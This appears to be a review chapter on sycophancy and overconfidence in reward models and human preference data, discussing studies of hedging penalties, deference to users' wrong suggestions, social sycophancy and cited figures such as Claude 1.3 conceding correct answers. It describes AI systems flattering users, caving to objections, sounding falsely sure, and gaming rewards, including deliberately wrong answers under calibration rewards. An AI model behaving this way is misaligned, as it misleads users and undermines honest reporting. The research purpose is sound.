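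To check raters' attention in the same experiment, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked the misplaced answer as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, even though neither depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an overall impression, which then affects how they judge the details. If so, raters could also judge a polished answer to be more accurate and consistent than it is.

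### Agreement with the user

The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or more authoritative. They coded each feature as +1, −1, or 0 for a tie, and used logistic regression to predict the human choice from a weighted sum of the features. The regression predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

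With other features held equal, no single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. At β = 0.1, even that small gap would raise the optimal policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 83%.

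GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" that the user had stated or implied. This feature covers both sycophancy and ordinary good service. If someone asks for a vegetarian recipe, a rater is right to choose one over a beef stew, and there is nothing wrong with agreeing with a user who has the facts right. The regression can't separate these cases from sycophancy, so its result doesn't mean that raters prefer to see false beliefs confirmed.

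The regression controls for truthfulness only as well as GPT-4 could recognise it. If GPT-4 judged a wrong answer to be true because it was well written, the regression would attribute the rater's choice to the wrong cause. Sharma and colleagues tested how much an unmeasured feature might matter by removing the measured features one at a time and refitting the model. Agreement remained among the strongest predictors, although authoritativeness overtook it in some runs. This makes it less likely that a missing feature similar to the measured ones would change the result, but a feature that behaves differently still could. Nor can a regression on existing pairs show what raters would have chosen if the same answer had agreed less.

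*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers altered answers to strengthen a particular trait, then asked people to compare the versions. People preferred the more sycophantic version only about 50% of the time, while language models acting as judges preferred it 75–85% of the time. These results substantially change the picture from 2023, when human raters were the main suspected cause of sycophancy. However, raters who are indifferent to sycophancy, as the 50% average implies, do nothing to train it out of a model.

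The raters' own explanations contain few signs of bias. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had to justify their choices in writing and were told to focus on substance. A language model then searched these justifications for features like those Sharma and colleagues had studied. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned a similarity to the prompt that could count as sycophantic. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which has shorter justifications, 62.4% of the justifications on science and mathematics and 55.1% of those on code contained words related to correctness, such as "accurate".

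The paper on the 2024 dataset credits the guidance given to raters, and clear instructions may well have helped. But people can report only the reasons they are aware of. A crowd-worker who missed an error because the answer sounded authoritative would presumably write that the answer was accurate, and the analysis would count this as a judgement about correctness.

### Familiar text

Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how much raters prefer typical text has a similar problem, even though it compares only answers with the same correctness rating. The evidence for the preference is statistically strong. The estimates from both language models are more than eight times their margins of error, and the researchers also found the preference in other datasets.

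One explanation for the raters' preference draws on findings from psychology. People tend to like what they have seen before. They also tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and to accept information with less scrutiny when it fits what they already believe.

If easy text seems truer, though, style also affects the correctness ratings. Suppose a smoothly written answer with a small mistake and an awkwardly written answer without one both get a 4 for correctness. The comparison would treat them as equally correct and miss the part of the smooth answer's advantage that is already in its rating. But the estimate could also overstate bias, because unusual text is sometimes confusing or off the point, and raters have good reason to find such an answer less helpful even when every statement in it is true. The data show that raters prefer typical text at equal correctness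 ratings, but not how much of that preference is a mistake.

### Why raters might choose this way

Lack of time is the simplest explanation. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd-workers £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time the worker had to read the prompt and two answers, look for seven kinds of error in each, and score each overall. The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few could have checked more than one or two claims.

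Under these conditions, people fall back on whatever is quick to judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this as a common way that labels go wrong. Another is that when the answers have different strengths and weaknesses, raters may have no settled preference and make one up on the spot from whichever quality stands out, which is more likely to be wording or layout than accuracy. The paper suggests letting raters who can't decide answer "unsure" without penalty instead of making them choose.

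Checking answers for errors can also change what raters look for. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked the answers for errors and from people who had not. The first group's scores tracked the errors more closely in almost every category.

Even a careful rater can miss an error outside their knowledge. Sharma and colleagues sorted 266 common misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty. For each one, five crowd-workers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively with the mistake. They were not allowed to look anything up. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test hard on purpose by selecting each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The results show what can happen when raters can't check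 a persuasive false answer, as is common in specialised fields.

Courtesy could bias the labels even when the rater knows the truth. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may choose the answer that feels more supportive, or that spares the user embarrassment, without sharing the user's belief. This would be a real preference about how to treat people, so giving raters more time or better reference works would not remove it. The even split in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests that this preference is not strong on average, though it may matter more in emotional conversations than in factual ones.

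Finally, a rater may believe the same falsehood as the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that rewards become more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts. Suppose that people who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and people who don't hold the belief choose that answer 30% of the time. If one independent rater in five shares the belief, the agreeing answer wins 40% of comparisons, and the reward gap is −0.41, which discourages agreement. If only users who hold the belief label the same answers, the agreeing answer wins 80%, and the gap is +1.39, which strongly encourages agreement.

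Verhoeven and colleagues provide indirect evidence from two datasets, PRISM and Community, in which users judged answers in their own conversations. Measures of sycophancy explained little of how well reward models predicted these users' choices. For users who were not in the training data, predictions were even worse when only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question. If users strongly favoured answers that went along with them, the reward models should have learned to predict those choices.

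This is mild evidence against a strong bias among people who label their own conversations. But an answer can accept someone's framing without endorsing a false belief, and Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal estimates. Their data also include no independent raters for comparison. A direct test would be to collect prompts that contain false beliefs, have both their writers and strangers label the same pairs of answers, and train a reward model on each set of labels.

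## Tests of how reward models score confidence and hedging

Raters' labels leave it unclear whether people responded to an answer's wording or its content. With a reward model, an experimenter can separate the two by scoring two versions of the same answer that differ only in how confident they sound. For example, "Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe Nouakchott" name the same city as the capital of Mauritania, so any difference in their scores comes from the added words.

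Researchers summarise such tests either by the reward gap or by a win rate, the percentage of cases in which one version scores higher. A win rate doesn't show how much higher. If a reward model gave every unhedged answer a bonus of 0.01, the unhedged version would beat an otherwise identical hedged version 100% of the time, but a bonus that small would rarely decide between two different answers. To see whether the bonus is large enough to matter, researchers have to compare answers that also differ in correctness, such as a hedged correct answer and an unhedged wrong one.

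### Plain statements, strengtheners and hedges

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the OpenAssistant reward model whose training data they had also examined. They scored answers to questions about countries' capitals, worded with 30 expressions that language models often use. Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and hedges scored 5.9 points below plain statements, while strengtheners scored 3.2 points below them.

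People in the same study relied on strengthened statements about as often as on plain ones, so they agreed with the reward model only in ranking hedged statements last. But reliance is different from preference, since someone may find "I'm 100% certain" irritating and still believe it.

The hedging penalty is suspiciously large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 means that raters would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time, but in the reward model's training data they chose plain texts over hedged ones only slightly more than half the time. The likely reason is that the test responses, as Zhou and colleagues describe them, were only openings such as "I think it's", with no capital named, and raters had not compared texts like that. Some common hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", also read like refusals, which raters dislike for other reasons. Later tests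 of the same reward model with complete answers found a much weaker preference for plain statements.

Other reward models may treat emphasis differently. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a check in which a Skywork reward model scored the more confident wording lower and another model, ArmoRM, scored it higher. The check used only two pairs of responses, so it does little more than justify a larger test.

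### Confidence stated as a number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models score verbalised confidence. They used RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better response, called "chosen", and a worse one, called "rejected". They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10 and ended each response with a line such as "Confidence: 2". They chose the numbers at random, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high, so the numbers did not depend on the quality of the response.

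The reward models consistently scored a response higher when it came with a high confidence number than when the same response came with a low one. This happened with both chosen and rejected responses. Without any numbers, both models in the main experiment were good at picking the chosen response. When the researchers gave the chosen response a low number and the rejected one a high number, the models picked the rejected response far more often.

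One of those two models, ArmoRM, was a conventional, separate reward model. The other, Tulu 2 DPO, was a language model trained directly on preference pairs, and the change in its probabilities relative to the reference policy serves as an implicit reward. The bias appeared in both, so it does not depend on having a separate model to do the scoring.

When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction to rate confidence and kept only the numbers, the bias weakened but remained. This suggests that the reward models were responding partly to what the numbers meant in context, not just to larger digits. Digits may still have played some part, because a later study switched to the words "low", "medium" and "high" after finding that some reward models favoured particular ratings on numerical scales.

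A reward model's preference for high confidence in a rejected response is clearly a fault only if the response is false. A rejected response in RewardBench may instead be worse because of its tone or length. One of the responses that Leng and colleagues modified explains how to detail a car, a question with no single correct answer. When they later built their own training data, they left out mathematics pairs in which both responses probably reached the same solution, because teaching a reward model that the rejected one deserved low confidence would be misleading.

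### Hedges on correct and incorrect answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by using questions with known answers. Its four datasets contain about 27,000 test questions in total. GSM8K-MC contains school mathematics problems, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, BigBench is a mixture of reasoning tasks, and PlausibleQA pairs factual questions with believable wrong answers. Each answer came in two versions, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

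They also stated what a reward model should do if it is competent at the task. Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U an expression of uncertainty. The ideal ordering is

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A reward model should score an unhedged correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer.

Four of the five reward models were recent and near the top of their field, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, here called DeBERTa after its architecture. The table shows the range of results across the four datasets, except for the fall in accuracy, which is an average. A reward model that followed the ideal ordering would score close to 100% in the first two columns of results.

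| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 22.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9.4 points |

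Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, so in at least 22 of every 100 pairs, on average, the hedge turned a correct ranking into a wrong one. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the hedged correct answer lost to the unhedged wrong answer more often than it won. The penalty for hedging therefore often outweighs correctness, which a win rate between hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer could not have shown.

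DeBERTa lost only 9.4 points, probably because it had little accuracy to lose. Adding those points back to its average suggests that it chose correctly only about half the time even without hedges. If the gap of 5.9 from the test with capital cities applied to complete answers, DeBERTa should have scored plain wrong answers above their hedged versions almost every time, but it did so in only 61–73% of cases.

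The result closest to the ideal came from AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time. On the mathematics problems, the same model did so only 6% of the time. A reward model's bias against hedging may therefore vary a great deal with the kind of question, so a single figure for it can be misleading.

Fein and colleagues also tested stated confidence by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answers. They calculated the correlation between which label raised the score most and whether the reward model had picked the correct answer. This measures whether the preferred label changes with correctness, so a reward model that always preferred "high" would show no correlation.

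The highest correlation was 0.35, for Skywork-Llama-8B, followed by 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and zero for DeBERTa. Even at 0.35, correctness accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the preferred label (0.35² ≈ 0.12). Skywork-Llama-8B did best on this test but had one of the largest losses on the hedging test, so a reward model can apparently react sensibly to a label such as "confidence: low" and still mark down "I'm not entirely sure".

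### Generative judges

These experiments mostly used reward models that return a single number, but studies of language models as judges have found similar biases. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that most of the judges it tested gave lower scores to answers containing hedges or strengtheners, and that hedges lowered scores more. The effect was smaller in larger models. The two Skywork-Qwen reward models, which share a training method, fit this pattern only loosely. Hedging reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 31 points and still reduced the larger model's by 23, although the larger model is more than ten times the size.

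With a generative judge, the bias also depends on the instructions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how far the verdicts moved in its favour. The shift was at most 2 percentage points with the most resistant judging format, 4 to 11 points with the baseline format, and 8 to 14 points with a more structured format. The structured format apparently produced a larger shift because an assertive tone earned extra credit on rubric dimensions such as fluency and authority. A more detailed rubric may therefore let tone affect the total in more ways. However, a developer can change a judge's instructions much more easily than retrain a reward model.

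### Whether favouring confidence is a mistake

One defense of these reward models is that confidence is evidence of knowledge. The exam answers that Zhou and colleagues collected fit this view, and so do the results of *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), in which hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The odds of being right were therefore about 2.6 times as high without a hedge. A judge who doesn't know which of two answers is right has good reason to choose the unhedged one.

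But this evidence is weak. Three-quarters of the wrong answers in the same study had no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Odds of 2.6 to 1 against the hedged answer should settle only close calls. If exactly one of two answers is right, and a judge's other evidence makes the hedged one more than about 72% likely to be right, the judge should still choose it. Some of the choices that hedging reversed in Fein and colleagues' tests may have been close calls, but nobody measured how certain the reward models were.

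A clearer test is whether the reward model still prefers plain wording when it rates the answer as wrong, because a judge that has already decided whether an answer is correct has no further use for evidence about correctness. Fein and colleagues divided the correct answers into those the reward model had ranked above the wrong alternative and those it had ranked below. The reward model was mistaken about the second group, but given that mistake, it should have favoured the hedged versions of those answers.

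The three Skywork models scored the plain version higher 79–100% of the time even when they had not ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, compared with 91–100% when they had. On the mathematics problems, all four newer models scored the plain version higher at least 99% of the time in both groups. AllenAI-Llama-8B was again the exception on PlausibleQA, where it scored the plain version higher 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 24% when it had not. A reward model's response to hedges can therefore depend on how it ranked the answers, but for most of these models the effect was slight.

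The difference matters because of what it teaches a policy. Take a policy whose answer has a probability p of being correct, and let

- a = r(C) − r(C+U), the cost of hedging a correct answer
- b = r(I+U) − r(I), the benefit of hedging a wrong one

On average, hedging changes the score by (1 − p) · b − p · a. When both a and b are positive, as the ideal ordering allows, hedging pays if

p < b / (a + b)

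If a and b are equal, the policy does best by hedging whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. If b is three times a, the threshold rises to 75%. If a is zero, hedging is better whenever there is any chance of error, so the policy would learn to qualify everything. The defender is therefore right, at least, that some reward for plain correct answers is desirable.

When b is negative, hedging lowers the expected score whatever the value of p, so even a policy that is 95% likely to be wrong scores higher on average by sounding sure. In 19 of the 20 combinations that Fein and colleagues tested, the plain version of a wrong answer won more often than the hedged one. Win rates don't give the average score gap, but if the average also favors the plain version, those reward models give a policy no incentive ever to admit doubt.

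*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a reward for accuracy plus calibration can lead a language model to give wrong answers deliberately, because low confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong is perfectly calibrated. The ideal ordering also removes this incentive. An honest hedged answer scores r(C+U) when it is right and r(I+U) when it is wrong, so on average it scores at least as well as a deliberate mistake, which scores at most r(I+U).

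Training also weakens the correlation between confident wording and correctness that would justify rewarding confidence. A policy can drop "I'm not sure" from its answers without learning anything new. Once it has done this for wrong answers as well as right ones, confident wording no longer indicates knowledge, but a fixed reward model still rewards it. A bonus that helped predict correctness in the original data can therefore become useless or harmful as training proceeds.

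### Longer answers

In the hedging test by Fein and colleagues, every answer was one short sentence that began with a single hedge covering the whole sentence. Longer answers contain many claims, with hedges spread among them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), which trained reward models on pairs that included harmful advice, counted almost six hedge words per medical answer of about 230 tokens. If each hedge lowered the score by the same amount, six would lower it six times as much as one. If the score depends on the general tone, the sixth might not lower it at all. The tests on short answers can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

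They also cannot show whether a reward model's score depends on which claim is hedged. In an answer about a medicine, what it treats might be certain but the dose uncertain. Putting "possibly" before the dose shows the reader what to check, but putting it before the medicine's purpose is misleading. A reward model that reacted only to the presence of "possibly" would score both versions about the same.

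Hedges also differ in strength. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 44% when it began "I think it's", and 64% when it began "I'm fairly certain it's". The prefix that Fein and colleagues used is closer to the strongly hedged end of this range, so milder hedges may lower the score less. Some expressions of uncertainty may even raise it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B and listed "quantified uncertainty" among six possible reward hacks, along with polished or prestigious language. A reward hack is normally a feature that earns a response a higher score than it deserves, so a precise-looking margin of error may raise the score from a reward model that would penalise "I'm not sure".

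The ideal ordering is hard to apply to open-ended requests, such as advice on whether to change careers, because they have no correct or incorrect answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a standard that does not need an answer key. A response shows unsupported confidence if it states conclusions more firmly than its own evidence or reasoning justifies. This suits long answers, since they usually give reasons. However, someone has to judge whether the reasons are good enough, and a judge influenced by an assertive tone could make the same error.

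Some evidence suggests that hedging affects scores outside one-sentence answers. Fein and colleagues weakened the reward models' response to hedging and looked at the 257 comparisons on RewardBench 2 in which the preferred response changed. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred responses at 3.29 on average, against 2.40 for the ones they replaced. The bias against hedging had therefore influenced some choices between ordinary responses, although the difference in expressed uncertainty was modest.

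Length makes the effect of hedging harder to isolate. Even the short hedge adds seven words to a four-word answer, so a fairer comparison would add seven neutral words to the plain version. Length and hedging are more closely linked in longer answers because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, language models can write more when they are unsure, by hedging, qualifying and elaborating. A reward model that penalises long answers could therefore discourage hedging even if it had no bias against hedges themselves.

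## Tests of how reward models score agreement with the user

Researchers tested hedging by keeping the question and changing the answer. Tests of agreement can do the same, or they can keep the answer and change the question, because agreement depends on what the user has said. For example, "Canberra" contradicts a user who asks for the capital of Australia only if the user adds "I think it's Sydney". Scores are comparable only within a single prompt, so researchers either check whether the user's opinion changes which answer scores highest or compare agreeing and correcting answers to the same message.

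### Persuasive mistakes and corrections

Sharma and colleagues ran an early test on the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Claude 2. This preference model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They gave it the 266 misconceptions, along with the persuasive answers agreeing with the user, that they also showed to crowd-workers. They paired each of these answers with two kinds of correction. The first was written by a person and said only that the user was wrong, while the second was written by a language model and also explained why.

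The preference model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, although on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. The bare corrections therefore probably lost largely because they contained so little information, and the 95% figure doesn't show that the model hardly responded to truth.

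The 45% is also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2, a model closely related to the preference model, rated them to be true, and the hardest were those it rated most likely. A preference model that made the same factual errors would score the agreeing answer higher even if agreement itself added nothing to the score. The agreeing answers also had an advantage because they had been selected for their high scores from another Anthropic preference model. The test shows that a persuasive falsehood can outscore the truth, but not how much of its score comes from agreeing with the user.

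### Right and wrong suggestions

To control for ignorance, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions for which a reward model scored the correct option above all the wrong ones. They then added a user's suggestion to each question, such as "I think the answer is 42", and had the model score the options again. The suggestion was wrong in one version and right in the other. They used the same five reward models and four datasets as in their hedging test.

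A separate analysis measured how often a correct suggestion led the reward model to the correct answer on questions it had first got wrong. The last column of the table gives the range of results across the four datasets.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion | Adopts a right suggestion after an initial mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 35–57% |
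| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 27–50% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 19–69% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% | 70–96% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 28–61% |

A reward model that judged the answers purely on correctness would side with 0% of the user's wrong suggestions (first column) and 100% of the right ones (second column). One that always sided with the user would get 100% in both columns, and one that always opposed the user would get 0% in both. A low rate of siding with wrong suggestions could therefore come from judging correctness well or from opposing the user regardless, and the rate for right suggestions shows which.

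The second rate also separates two reward models that look about equally sycophantic in the first column. AllenAI-Llama-8B sided with right suggestions 41 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, so its agreement depended a good deal on whether the suggestion was right. DeBERTa agreed about equally often in both cases. It sided with right suggestions only 60% of the time, which is odd because it had already chosen the same answers before the user suggested them. DeBERTa was close to chance on several of these tests, so many of its correct answers were probably guesses that any extra sentence could change.

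Fein and colleagues argue that favoring a wrong suggestion is clearly a fault when the reward model can identify the right answer on its own. This is mostly convincing, but a reward model may rank the right answer first by only a tiny margin. A person who only slightly favors an answer can reasonably give weight to someone else's opinion, and the rates of 24% to 63% probably include some deference of this kind.

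The last column matters because deference is most useful when the reward model can't identify the right answer by itself. AllenAI-Llama-8B often accepted wrong suggestions, but it was also the best at using correct ones. Skywork-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions much less often, but after an initial mistake it adopted a correct suggestion at most about half the time.

The kind of question also made a large difference. Skywork-Llama-8B followed a wrong suggestion 12% of the time on PlausibleQA's factual questions and 51% of the time on school mathematics. On mathematics it also followed correct suggestions 50% of the time after a mistake, so correct and wrong suggestions changed its choice about equally often.

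A further analysis by Fein and colleagues suggests why this might happen. They trained a simple linear classifier on the reward models' internal activations to distinguish agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one. Its AUROC was 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The same method distinguished hedged from direct answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00. These reward models therefore seem to represent agreement in much the same way whether or not the user is right, at least as far as a linear method can detect.

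### Many agreeing and correcting answers

Both of those tests compare only a few answers per question, but a policy can agree or disagree in many ways. Shapira and colleagues estimated the average reward gap by sampling 128 answers to each prompt. They used hidden instructions to tell the language model to support the user's view in 64 answers, and to put accuracy first and correct the user in the other 64. One user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." The agreeing answer explained how the body converts muscle tissue into fat, while the correcting answer said this can't happen.

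The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and scored correcting answers higher on the rest. The proportions were similar across the question sets and across the three reward models, which were openly available, had learned from human comparisons, and had between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that companies often use much larger reward models, so the result may not carry over to the newest systems.

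These reward models favoured the agreeing answers on 30–40% of the prompts, compared with about half for a reward model that responded to neither truth nor agreement. But a positive gap makes agreement more common early in training, so a developer who used one of these reward models would be encouraging false agreement on about a third of such prompts, even though the models tended to favour correction overall.

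Some of those positive gaps may not be caused by the user's opinion. Unlike Fein and colleagues, Shapira and colleagues did not limit the test to questions that the reward models could answer. If a reward model treats the claim that muscle turns into fat as true, it will favour the answer that says so whether or not the user has suggested it. Scoring the same 128 answers after a neutral version of the question would show how much the user's suggestion adds to the gap.

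The hidden instructions could also have affected the style of the answers. Shapira and colleagues note that a model told to be supportive may write in a more encouraging or assertive tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment. This is a realistic concern, because Lamparth and colleagues found that length and sycophancy are linked in language models' answers. Differences in style could bias the result in either direction, since a reward model that gives detailed explanations higher scores might favour corrections for their length.

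A few of the questions don't suit the test. In one, the user asks, "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue. There is no misconception to correct, so an answer that agrees is hardly sycophantic.

### Replies to a challenge

In some of these tests, the user objects to the assistant's answer. The prompt contains a question, the assistant's answer, and the user's reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The reward model then scores the assistant's next response. The score can therefore favour standing firm or giving in, even though the reward model's input does not include the user's reaction to that response.

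The challenge test looks at which reply to a rejection the reward model scores highest. The rejected answer is part of the prompt, and the test does not concern its score. This differs from using a complaint as a label, where a thumbs-down can teach a reward model to give the rejected answer a lower score.

Shapira and colleagues included challenges of this kind. Agreeing replies scored higher on average slightly more often after a challenge than after a simple suggestion. In one example, the assistant has correctly said that avoiding false statements protects a person against defamation claims in the United States, and the user doubts it. To agree, the assistant has to abandon its correct answer and justify another. A reward model that favoured consistency should penalise this reversal, but the slightly higher rate suggests that consistency had little effect on the scores, or that something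 else, such as an apologetic tone, made up for the reversal.

An objection is still some evidence of a mistake, because users presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose 90% of an assistant's first answers are right, and users object to 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Then only 60% of the answers they object to are right. The assistant should check its work after an objection, but if it learns nothing new, it should usually keep its answer.

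If most of the complaints in a reward model's training data were justified, conceding would usually have been the better reply, and the model might learn to reward concessions even when the first answer was correct. Neither study tested this possible explanation.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier used the same challenge on finished assistants, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. This showed how extreme the behaviour could be in 2023, but it did not show which answers Claude's reward model would have scored highest.

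### Feelings and conduct

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels, relationships and worries, where there is no answer key. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, extended the idea of sycophancy to these conversations. They define it as excessive protection of the user's "face", a sociological term for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. Their framework, ELEPHANT, covers five behaviours:

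- emotional validation, which means reassuring the user without criticism
- indirect language, such as hedged suggestions in place of firm advice
- indirect action, which means suggesting ways of coping that leave the situation as it is
- accepting the framing, which means leaving the user's assumptions unchallenged
- moral endorsement, which means telling users they did nothing wrong when other people think they did

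To test whether preference data reward these behaviours, Cheng and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language. They did not differ detectably from the rejected answers in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing.

The two behaviours that differed mainly concern wording, while the two that didn't concern substance. So the data show a preference for gentler answers, but not for answers that leave a user's mistaken assumptions unchallenged. Indirect language includes hedging, however, and hedged answers tended to be less preferred in the datasets Zhou and colleagues examined. The results may differ because tentativeness sounds tactful in advice about a marriage but ignorant in an answer to a factual question.

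However, gentle wording isn't necessarily sycophantic. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote people's answers to sound more receptive to the other person's view without changing the answers' conclusions. The rewritten answers scored higher on a combined measure of social sycophancy, and three of the measure's four parts came from ELEPHANT. Some of the social sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues found in the preferred answers may therefore have been ordinary courtesy.

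Moral endorsement is the most worrying of the five behaviours, but Cheng and colleagues measured it only in language models' answers, not in preference data. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, eight language models said the poster was not in the wrong in 42% of the cases where the community had blamed the poster. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 deployed models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than people did when answering requests for advice.

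The behaviour behind these rates may have been there before any reward model was involved. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on conduct in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and rate from 0 to 6 how far each answer agreed with it. They did this for three datasets of human preferences: Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website; HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had analysed; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

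Each margin in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. A positive margin means that people tended to choose the answer that agreed more.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
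| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was small, partly because many pairs were tied. Among the untied pairs, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. If nothing else differed between the answers, those win rates would correspond to reward gaps of about 0.36 and 0.10. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference was stronger for valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, than for invalid moral ones.

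Chatbot Arena is a troubling exception. Its voters favoured agreement most strongly when someone made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Their preference for agreement also grew from 7.8 points when the claim had minor consequences to 16.3 when it had major ones. In HH-RLHF, the same comparison showed the preference falling from 12.5 points to 2.9.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that judging answers to one's own messages makes the bias stronger. Chatbot Arena's voters do this, and its result fits the conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers, and any of these could explain the contrast. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that preference data can teach sycophancy, but only through particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions. They add that even data full of valid claims could teach a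 reward model a broader link between agreement and reward. Training a reward model on each dataset would show whether that happens.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Averaging these results would not give a meaningful rate of sycophancy for reward models, because the percentages count different things. Even a scorer that responded to neither truth nor agreement would get a different result on each test.

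| Study | What the percentage counts | Result for an indifferent scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Misconceptions for which one persuasive agreeing answer beats one correction | 50% |
| Fein and colleagues | Questions for which the suggested option scores highest | 25% with four options |
| Shapira and colleagues | Prompts for which 64 agreeing answers outscore 64 corrections on average | 50% |
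| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus pairs in which they chose the less agreeable one | 0 |

The DeBERTa reward model's results varied greatly with the design of the test. In the test by Fein and colleagues, it favoured wrong suggestions 63% of the time. In the test by Shapira and colleagues, what is probably the same model favoured agreement on only about 30–40% of prompts. Fein and colleagues used short answers to questions that DeBERTa had first got right, while Shapira and colleagues used full explanations, many of which may have given the model a stronger basis for preferring the correction.

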